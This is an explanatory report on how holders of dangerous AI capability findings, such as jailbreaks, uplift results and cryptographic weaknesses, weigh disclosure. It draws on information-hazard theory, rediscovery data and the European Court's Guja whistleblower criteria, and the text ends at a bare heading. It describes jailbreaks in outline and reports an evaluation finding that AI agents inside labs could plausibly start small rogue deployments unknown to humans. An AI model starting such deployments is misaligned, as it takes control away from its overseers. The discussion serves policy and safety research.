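# Deciding whether to disclose dangerous AI capability findings

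## The findings, the people who hold them and their choices

AI developers, government institutes, nonprofit organisations and independent researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities and for gaps in the safeguards meant to prevent their misuse. A test may show that a model gives novices real help with a weapon, or that a few lines of text are enough to get round its refusals. Whoever finds this out has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Publishing the finding can force the developer to fix the problem, and it lets legislators and customers judge a risk they bear, but it can also inform people who want to exploit it.

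The dilemma is older than AI, and three fields have rules for parts of it. In human rights law, the European Court of Human Rights weighs six factors, the Guja criteria, when it decides whether punishing a whistleblower breaches freedom of expression. In software security, coordinated disclosure means that the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In the life sciences, experts review legitimate but easily misused research before publication.

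### Kinds of finding

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak was minor because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product, but anyone with access to those other models could test its claim. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal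 jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests and worry it most.

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the other resources open to them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, reports results from two such studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about one in three succeeded with the model. In the other, 153 people worked in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multistage task. Publishing only one of these results would mislead readers, because writing a plan is different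 from carrying it out. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

An uplift study is one form of dangerous-capability evaluation, which is any test of whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. CSIS counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, regardless of how impressive the skill looks. Some evaluations involve no human attacker. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a month assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing of it or permitting it. METR concluded that the agents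 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

Models also find weaknesses in systems that other people built. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies had told the public of "recent discoveries" by AI companies that affected some cryptographic systems,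 and had said that these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

These findings differ in who can act on them. Anthropic answered the Fable 5 jailbreak in under three weeks by training a new filter. The cryptographic weakness is mathematical and cannot be patched, so everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to move to newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to complete their own move before the first half of 2027. An alarming uplift result may have no patch either. It calls for a decision about whether to release the model and with which safeguards, and outsiders may want a say.

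### Knowing that and knowing how

Publishing a dangerous capability finding can create an information hazard, which the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as the risk that true information will do harm, or help someone do harm, if it spreads. The definition excludes false alarms because it covers only true information. Bostrom deliberately left aside whether the harm outweighs the good, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be something people ought to publish. The public interest, which weighs in favor of disclosure, is the public's legitimate stake, beyond mere curiosity, in knowing something that affects its safety, its rights or its government.

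The public often needs to know one part of a finding while the danger lies in another. Legislators deciding whether to regulate a model need to know that it can help someone make a weapon. They have little use for the prompt that produced the help or for the help itself, which are what an attacker would want. An obvious compromise is to disclose that the model can help and withhold the prompt and its output, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December.

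The compromise still gives away some information, though. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification. His example is the fission bomb. A well-prepared developer who has the idea can work out the details, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. He adds attention hazards, which arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm, and a warning that singles out the most potent shortens the search. The companies did not say why the December statement left out the timing of the discoveries as well as the methods, but a worry like this may be the reason, since a date can give a competitor an idea of how hard the search was.

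Outsiders cannot reproduce a result from a summary that leaves out the method, so readers of the December statement have to trust that the weaknesses exist. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to what is being hidden. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, which he considers rather dull and which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

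### Who holds a finding

An outside researcher usually has the same access as any customer. That is enough to discover a jailbreak, but it can make test results hard to interpret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that when a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the ability or may be following an instruction from its developer, and an evaluator needs non-public information to tell which.

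Outside researchers have signed no confidentiality agreement, so they are freer to speak than anyone else who holds such findings, but their testing can carry legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers who keep to stated rules, may not clearly cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that yield help with biological or chemical weapons, but only from researchers whom they accept and who agree to keep their findings confidential, which means giving up much of their freedom to speak in exchange for having their reports considered.

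Contracted evaluators have more access but may be less free to disclose what they find. A developer may give them information about a model's training data, configuration and safety measures, along with the company's own test results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends the fullest form of this access, in which independent evaluators work inside the company and can use its systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

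Evaluators must be discreet in return for this access, and METR (2026) has described its own confidentiality practices in some detail. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses animal codenames for unreleased models. Staff may not comment on a company based on non-public information. They should even avoid confirming that METR does not have access to something, because if they deny it in one case, people could draw conclusions from their silence in another. What evaluators may publish depends on the contract. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, METR (2025) disclosed that its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no such veto, but each could redact its own non-public information. A company could also drop out without the public being told, as long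 as it had not yet approved any of that information for release.

An employee may know things that no evaluator thought to ask about, such as what a test result looked like before anyone rewrote it for publication, or which warnings management has already heard. But employees also owe their employer confidentiality and depend on that employer for their living. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but was not more specific. An outsider cannot tell from these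 accounts who is right, but the dispute shows that safety work with an outside body can be hard to distinguish from unauthorized disclosure.

The company sees more of the findings than anyone else and, within the law, has the most freedom to decide what to disclose. It also has a commercial reason to withhold bad news. Many developers have published safety frameworks, documents that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, but the promises on disclosure can be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where that would help. The company decides what to include, and the reviewers found no commitment to publish the evaluation reports on models it deploys.

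### Between silence and full publication

Few holders face a plain choice between telling everyone everything and telling nobody anything.

| Choice | Who learns what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody else learns of the finding | A holder who tells no one |
| Private notice to the developer | The developer gets the details | An outside researcher's email to xAI about a jailbreak, described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
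| Notice to a government | Officials get some or all of the details | The two companies' reports of cryptographic weaknesses to the US government |
| Public summary | Everyone learns that the danger exists | The joint statement of 5 December 2026 |
| Managed access | Vetted people get sensitive details, under conditions | An agreement between member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share safety information |
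| Delayed publication | Those who can fix the flaw learn first, everyone else later | Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, where researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing |
| Full disclosure | Everyone gets all the details at once | Jailbreaks that their finders post on X |

A holder can combine several of these, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and can start low in the table's order and move up, but can't move back down, because nobody can take back a published method. This favours starting small. However, waiting leaves users exposed, and someone with worse intentions may make the same discovery in the meantime.

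Even a cautious step takes some control away from the finder. A developer that receives a private notice can ignore it. A government can react more sharply than the finder or the developer thinks is warranted, as when Fable 5's users lost the model within three days of its launch over a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor. Summaries can also mislead readers. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing only that an assessment took place, without its findings, can create a false sense of security, since readers may assume the result was good. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material and the final say on the text for the evaluators.

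### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a publicly available model, and it yields what looks like substantial help with a biological weapon. She is not a biologist, so to learn whether the help is any good she would have to show it to one, which would itself spread the information. She writes to the developer and hears nothing. Something similar happened in October 2025, when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If the researcher posts the jailbreak, the developer will probably act, but until it does, everyone who reads her post has the method. If she keeps quiet, she is relying on nobody else finding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give reason to doubt that nobody will, since research by one of them found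 tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

Suppose an employee of a developer knows that an internal evaluation produced an alarming result. Customers are already using the model, and the company has published nothing about the test. She could reveal that the result exists without revealing any method, so the information hazard is much smaller than the outside researcher's, though not zero. Her obstacles are the confidentiality agreement she signed, the likely loss of her job, and the limits of what she knows. The test may have been flawed. Colleagues may have fixed the problem since, or the company may have told a government in confidence, and she might be among the last to hear of either.

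## Estimating the harm and the benefit of publishing

Anyone deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding has to guess what would happen if they did. Writing the guess down as an estimate shows which assumptions matter most and lets other people dispute them, though it does not make the guess accurate. The harm depends on who could use the information, what it would add to what they already have, how soon they would have it anyway, and whether anyone can deploy a defence first. The benefits are harder to estimate because they go to many different readers.

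### Who could use it, and what it would add

Information enables an attack only if someone is both willing and able to misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) contrasts nuclear weapons, which only a state or a similarly capable group could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. Biological findings vary in the resources needed to misuse them, so a result that is harmless in the hands of a lone terrorist may be dangerous in those of a rogue state with money, equipment and trained staff.

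The most capable attackers may gain little from publication, because they can make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, place those who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone": they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the author releases. Ready-made attack code brings in people with hardly any skill, while an insight that only a few scientists could have reached brings in almost everyone else who can use it. A single AI paper can contain several items that help different groups. The idea matters most to strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, the code to weaker teams, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to people who cannot afford to train their own.

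Lewis and colleagues therefore base the decision to publish an easily rediscovered result on the attackers they expect. If there are a few highly sophisticated attackers, they probably know the result already, so sharing it widely mostly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing can be risky even when the insight is easy, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

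How much a finding helps an attacker also depends on what else the attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. That piece can be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. An AI model that could coach a novice through practical difficulties would supply this knowledge, so a jailbreak that unlocked such coaching might help an attacker more than another scientific paper would. Uplift studies can test whether current models can do this.

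### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's distinction between data, idea and attention hazards is useful because each affects a different part of the estimate. Data, such as the text of a jailbreak, raise the chance that someone who is already trying will succeed. An idea saves that person from having to find an approach. Attention can increase the number of people who try, even if they could have looked up everything they learn.

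Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme involved at least two of these hazards. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted the group to start the programme, which in Bostrom's terms is an attention hazard. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) add in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, took methods from the open scientific literature, which is closer to a data hazard. The group built a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it intended, so it evidently needed more than the published methods.

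An attention hazard can involve no technical information. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own.

Leaving the method out of a publication removes most of the data hazard, but much less of the hazard from drawing attention to the danger. A finder can reduce the remaining hazard by describing the danger only as precisely as the audience needs. For example, a legislator may need to know that a finding concerns biological weapons, but not which agent.

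A late attempt at secrecy can make things worse. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether someone should have released a result draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. It is better to consider the hazard before doing the work. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* applies this to flaws in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when pointing out such a flaw, since a practical demonstration may create more dangerous information.

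### A simple model of the added harm

A holder can combine the questions on the harm side in one multiplication:

**added harm = number of capable malicious actors × added yearly chance of success for each × loss per success × years until they would have it anyway or a fix lands**

The second input is only the chance that publication adds, so it excludes attackers who would have succeeded anyway. For the last input, the number of years, the holder counts to whichever event comes first. If a complete fix is in place before publication, the number of years is zero, and so is the added harm.

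All the numbers in the table are invented. They describe a finding about a weapon that could kill 10,000 people.

| Invented case | Actors | Added yearly chance for each | Deaths per success | Years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Summary without the method | 20 | 0.000002 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Full method, ten times as many actors | 200 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
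| Full method, fix ten times as fast | 20 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 1 |

Ten expected deaths means a one in 1,000 chance that publication leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise no attack. It is not a prediction that about ten people will die. For the summary, the chance of such an attack is one in 50,000.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one produces a tenfold error in the answer. If two inputs are both ten times too low or both ten times too high, the true figure for the full method could be 1,000 expected deaths or 0.1. Errors this large are easy to make, because few people could say with confidence whether there are 20 capable actors or 200, and nobody can observe a probability of 0.0001 directly.

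The comparison between the two ways of publishing is more reliable than either figure. In the table, publishing the full method is 50 times as harmful as publishing the summary, and that ratio would be the same with 200 actors or a loss of 100 lives, because those inputs cancel out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a similar point about far more elaborate models, which can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the possible countermeasures in the same order.

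This cancellation no longer holds once attention hazards are included. Suppose that publishing either the full method or the summary inspires five more groups to try, and that each would have a 0.0001 chance per year of succeeding using what is already public. These groups add about 2.5 expected deaths to the summary's 0.2, and 5 to the full method's 10, because they would have the method as well. The full method is then between five and six times as harmful as the summary, rather than 50 times. The summary is still much safer, but almost all of its harm now comes from the attention it attracts, which further redaction would hardly reduce.

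The inputs also depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, though an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Similarly, a method that greatly raises the chance of success will probably also attract more people, so someone who underestimates one input may well underestimate the other.

#### Rare catastrophes

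The model is least reliable when the worst outcome is very unlikely and very large. If one successful attack in a hundred got out of control and killed ten million people, and the other invented numbers stayed the same, the average loss per success would rise from 10,000 deaths to about 110,000. The expected harm of publishing the full method would rise from 10 deaths to about 110. More than nine tenths of that harm would depend on the guess of one in a hundred, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

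Scoring systems can hide this. Atanda and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, rate findings from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence, and use a grid to choose the response. They warn that such a grid can put a likelihood of 0.01% in the same band as one of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For severe but improbable events, they recommend calculating the expected value directly. This avoids the problem with bands, but the data are still lacking. Forecasters can check a flood model against past floods, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. They add that many models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, and so give a lower bound. A holder who estimates the harm from the one misuse they have thought of also gets a lower bound.

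It can therefore be more useful to identify the worst plausible case before putting any number on it. Lewis and colleagues compare two findings this way. In 2013 scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. At worst, it could have become a new weapon of terror, but one that was hard to use on a large scale, so they think the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. In 2001 another group had published a modification of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, that killed vaccinated mice. At worst, this could have led to a smallpox that vaccines could not stop, which would threaten civilisation, so Lewis and colleagues want a higher bar for publication. They also hold that uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

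### How soon someone else would find it

The number of years in the model depends partly on independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same thing without the first finder's help. Researchers have measured this for software vulnerabilities, and their results differ widely.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. They counted a rediscovery when a second, separate party reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57, but the project's records were incomplete. For example, the records list one finder for Heartbleed, although two parties found it within days of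 each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found a much lower figure. It examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, code that takes advantage of flaws with no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years of data. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted about a year and a half or less.

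The rates for Chrome and Android are two to four times RAND's over a year, and 11 to 23 times RAND's over three months. This is partly because the researchers counted different flaws. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often for credit or a reward. RAND's came from specialists who kept flaws for use, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws with different techniques. The studies also measured different events. Herr and colleagues asked whether any two parties had reported the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart asked whether a flaw known to one skilled group had become public.

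The method of counting probably explains much of the wider gap in the early months. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a fix is out, so almost all the duplicates in Herr and colleagues' data would have been reported early. They also acknowledge that some reports may not have been independent, because one researcher's series of discoveries shows others where to look. However, criminals who find a flaw do not report it, which makes the count too low. Neither dataset is clearly better. Herr and colleagues' is larger and open to inspection, while RAND's is private and has usable dates for only about 127 exploits, but it may be closer to what a skilled attacker would have.

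Neither study measures how often a hostile party finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a holder most wants to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection to the RAND figures while discussing how the US government decides which flaws to keep to itself. Practitioners also disagree about how long exploits last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies such exploits, put their average life closer to one year than to 6.9. With no fix and the other invented numbers unchanged, expected deaths would be 20 after one year of exposure and 138 after 6.9 years.

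Both studies also cover a period before AI models searched for flaws on a large scale. Rediscovery is probably faster now, because searching takes less effort and similar models may look in similar places. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, which is consistent with faster rediscovery but isn't enough to estimate a rate.

A low rediscovery rate has two possible explanations, and Ablon and Bogart do not choose between them. Flaws may be so hard to find that few searchers succeed, or so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects users only modestly, because attackers can use another. The research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe suggests that universal jailbreaks are plentiful. If so, publishing one more would tell attackers little, and fixing it would do little to protect users. A finding about why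 a whole family of jailbreaks works would be more useful to both attackers and defenders.

The harm from staying silent also depends on rediscovery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five of the 20 actors already have the full method. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw stays open for two years, and the expected deaths are 5 × 0.0001 × 10,000 × 2 = 10. If she publishes, all 20 actors get the method, but the developer fixes the flaw within six months, so the expected deaths are also 10. Telling the developer privately would reduce them to 2.5 if it brought an equally fast fix. The private route is best as long as the developer acts, so evidence that deadlines speed up patches is very important.

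Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons like this, all of them publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the calculation and have researchers ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. The chance that attackers will discover the same thing themselves still counts, because no publication policy can prevent it. When several people hold the same finding, there is a separate risk that one over-optimistic member of the group publishes it for everyone.

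### What publication is good for

Publication has at least five uses, and they call for different details.

| Benefit | Who needs the finding | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | The developer, or whoever maintains the flawed system | The full method, so that they can reproduce the flaw and test a repair |
| Preparation | Organisations and people exposed to the danger | What is affected, how urgent it is and what to do |
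| Scientific checking | Independent specialists | The full method and data, and sometimes access to the model |
| Policy | Legislators and regulators | The size of the effect, the conditions under which it appears and how uncertain it is |
| Accountability | The public, journalists, courts and customers | What the developer knew, when it knew and what it did |

The people who fix the problem and the scientists who check the finding need the method, but there may be only a few dozen of them, and millions of others, such as customers and voters, can do without it. A bank that has to replace its cryptography must know which standards are affected and how long it has, but instructions for the attack would not help it. Policymakers often benefit from more detail about the experiment. A legislator who hears that a model "helps with biological weapons" should also learn whether the participants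 wrote a plan or worked in a laboratory, which can be disclosed without giving an attacker instructions.

Still, a summary that serves policy well may be wrong, and the botulinum case shows why scientific checking deserves separate weight. The discoverers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise the new toxin, and the journal allowed them to withhold its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about a hazard can make it harder to assess. In the model's terms, the first estimate of the loss was too high, and secrecy delayed its correction.

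The case also shows a weakness in the table. A holder who restricts the method to "those who need it" has to know who they are, and may leave out the person who would have found the error or the cure. Wider publication reaches people the holder would not have thought to include. This benefit is real but hard to quantify, so a purely numerical estimate will tend to omit it.

### Does publication help defenders less in AI?

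In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers could build such a model themselves, that defenders needed the real thing to study, and that secrecy was poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding was futile.

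Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments depend on conditions that software usually meets but AI may not. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw even if nobody publishes it. These conditions fail in other fields. After a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing knowledge about nuclear weapons favors attackers even more, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design a better bunker.

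Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI misuse closer to flaws in locks than to flaws in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people trust a familiar voice, a useful habit that is hard to change. Automatic detection is only a partial solution. The creators of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might also require surveillance of everyone's conversations. The defenders are also often large technology companies, whose own AI researchers may already know what would be published. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction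 of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020 about research papers and text generators, and their argument fits some of today's findings better than others. A jailbreak of a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, resembles a flaw in a website, because the developer can change the model or its filters in one place and every user gets the change at once. Anthropic took less than three weeks to respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak. By their criteria, which include whether someone can impose a solution centrally, this kind of finding is a fairly good candidate for publication after a fix. But a filter may stop one jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place, and publishing the details could then help attackers find a variant.

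An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies, so no fix ends the exposure. With the invented numbers, three weeks of exposure means about one expected death and two years means 40. But publishing a jailbreak may add much less to an attacker's chance of success when the model is open-weight, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The longer exposure therefore may not make secrecy more valuable. Learning that a model they can already download has a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed could make a large difference to them. A developer that finds such an ability *before* releasing the weights can still decide not to release them, so early disclosure to independent experts is most useful then.

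Findings about what AI can do to other systems support Shevlane and Dafoe's argument most strongly. If a hosted model can help with biological weapons, its developer can block that help for its own users, but the developer cannot make people immune or control what other companies' models do. Some software weaknesses also lack a quick patch, including the new cryptographic ones. The balance of harm and benefit therefore depends on whether a good defence exists, how fast it can spread and who has to act.

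Publication may still be justified even if it helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately count only the effects on misuse, and they say that the benefits they leave out, which are scientific progress, economic growth and civilian control over research, may outweigh the harm. They also note that openness lets outsiders see what happens inside AI laboratories, which is necessary for holding the laboratories to account. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy can hamper emergency response and make accidents more likely, because well-meaning people do not know what to avoid.

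The estimate can also depend on who makes it. A developer embarrassed by a finding has a reason to choose a high number of capable attackers and a low value for outside scrutiny. An independent researcher who wants recognition may lean the other way. Because each input could plausibly be ten times larger or smaller, either of them can reach the answer they prefer using numbers that no one could prove false.

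## How the European Court of Human Rights weighs a disclosure

When an employer or a state punishes someone for revealing a secret, a court may have to decide whether the disclosure was worth the harm it caused. In Europe, the final decision can fall to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The court has developed a test for whistleblowers in cases about prosecutors, nurses, intelligence staff and accountants. Its registry's guide to these cases, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, last updated on 28 February 2026, lists none about AI, so applying the test to AI findings means reasoning by analogy.

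### Article 10 and its exceptions

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". A state may restrict that freedom only for the purposes the article lists, which are national security, territorial integrity, public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, the reputation or rights of others, the protection of information received in confidence, and the authority and impartiality of the courts. A government would probably invoke national security or public safety to restrict disclosure of a finding about weapons. A company's ordinary internal documents fall more naturally under confidentiality or the rights of others.

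A restriction that serves one of these purposes must also have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its purpose. The Court also checks whether the national courts gave relevant and sufficient reasons. It allows national authorities some latitude, which it calls a margin of appreciation.

In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights read the national security and public safety grounds narrowly, so a state may rely on them only where it has shown that suppressing the information is necessary to protect them. The Court read the confidentiality ground more broadly. In English, "information received in confidence" could refer only to what a person learned on trust, but the French text covers confidential information in general. The Court adopted the wider meaning, which lets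 a state also invoke this ground against a journalist or other third party who publishes a leak. The state still has to show that the punishment was necessary.

### The six Guja criteria

The test takes its name from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). The Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed a staff member for giving the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 10 and set out six factors for judging such cases. Its Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears the most important cases, refined the factors in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). The Court examines each factor separately, in no fixed order and without ranking them, and then judges the case as a whole.

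#### Channel

Employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion, so the Court normally expects them to raise a concern with a superior or another competent body first, and to go public only as a last resort. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an energy company dismissed an employee over a letter to a prefect, a senior state official, about the condition of its electricity networks. The Court did not treat the letter as whistleblowing, because he knew of internal channels and had no convincing reason for not using them.

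An employee may depart from this order of priority and go straight to an outside body if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if the employer is likely to retaliate, or if the information concerns the essence of the employer's activity. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a nurse lost her job at a state-owned care company after she filed a criminal complaint about failings in the care of elderly people. The Court accepted that she could go outside the company, counted in her favour that she had not immediately turned to the media, and found a violation.

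#### Authenticity

Whistleblowers must check, as far as their circumstances allow, that their information is accurate and reliable. They do not have to prove it, and they can keep their protection if it later turns out to be wrong, because an employee rarely has all the facts.

*Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) shows how much it matters to verify a claim before disclosing it. A hospital dismissed a doctor who had filed a criminal complaint wrongly accusing a colleague of active euthanasia. The Court accepted that he had acted in good faith, but found no violation of his rights because he had not verified his suspicion as far as he could have.

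#### Good faith

The Court considers whether the person acted out of a personal grievance, a desire for gain or some other ulterior motive. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer gave a journalist information about his prison in exchange for money. The Court held that this was not whistleblowing, because the public interest was not his sole concern, and it found no violation. Even someone with an honest motive does not count as acting in good faith if they pass on a rumour with no evidence to support it.

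#### Public interest

The Court defines public interest broadly to include matters that affect people's well-being or the life of the community. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Romanian courts had convicted an intelligence service employee who disclosed recordings of tapped telephone calls and alleged that the service used irregular procedures. The Court gave weight to the surveillance's effect on the democratic foundations of the state, in a society with a history of close monitoring by secret services. It found a violation, so the Court can protect a disclosure even when it reveals an intelligence service's secrets.

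In paragraph 140 of *Halet*, the Court also grades the public interest in a disclosure by the conduct it reveals. The interest is strongest for unlawful acts, weaker for lawful but reprehensible acts, and weakest for matters that only spark a debate about whether they harm the public. The grading is not rigid, since the Court adds that lawful conduct may also be particularly important, as the failings in *Heinisch* were.

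According to paragraph 136, a court cannot assess the public interest without considering the duty of secrecy that the whistleblower broke. Many such duties exist to protect interests that Article 10 lists, such as public safety or other people's rights. So a court has to ask what the duty is meant to protect, particularly if the secret concerns third parties as well as the employer.

#### Detriment

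The Court weighs the public interest in a disclosure against the harm it did. In *Guja* the harm was to a public authority, and later cases added harm to the reputation and business interests of companies and hospitals. Paragraph 148 of *Halet* widened the criterion to "the detrimental effects, taken as a whole". The Court's examples include harm to the wider economy, property, professional secrecy and citizens' confidence in fair taxation.

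The judgment doesn't mention strangers who might suffer if someone misused the information, but a criterion that covers all detrimental effects seems bound to include them. A narrower one might have left out the main danger of publishing a weapons method, which is to those strangers rather than to the developer.

#### Severity of the sanction

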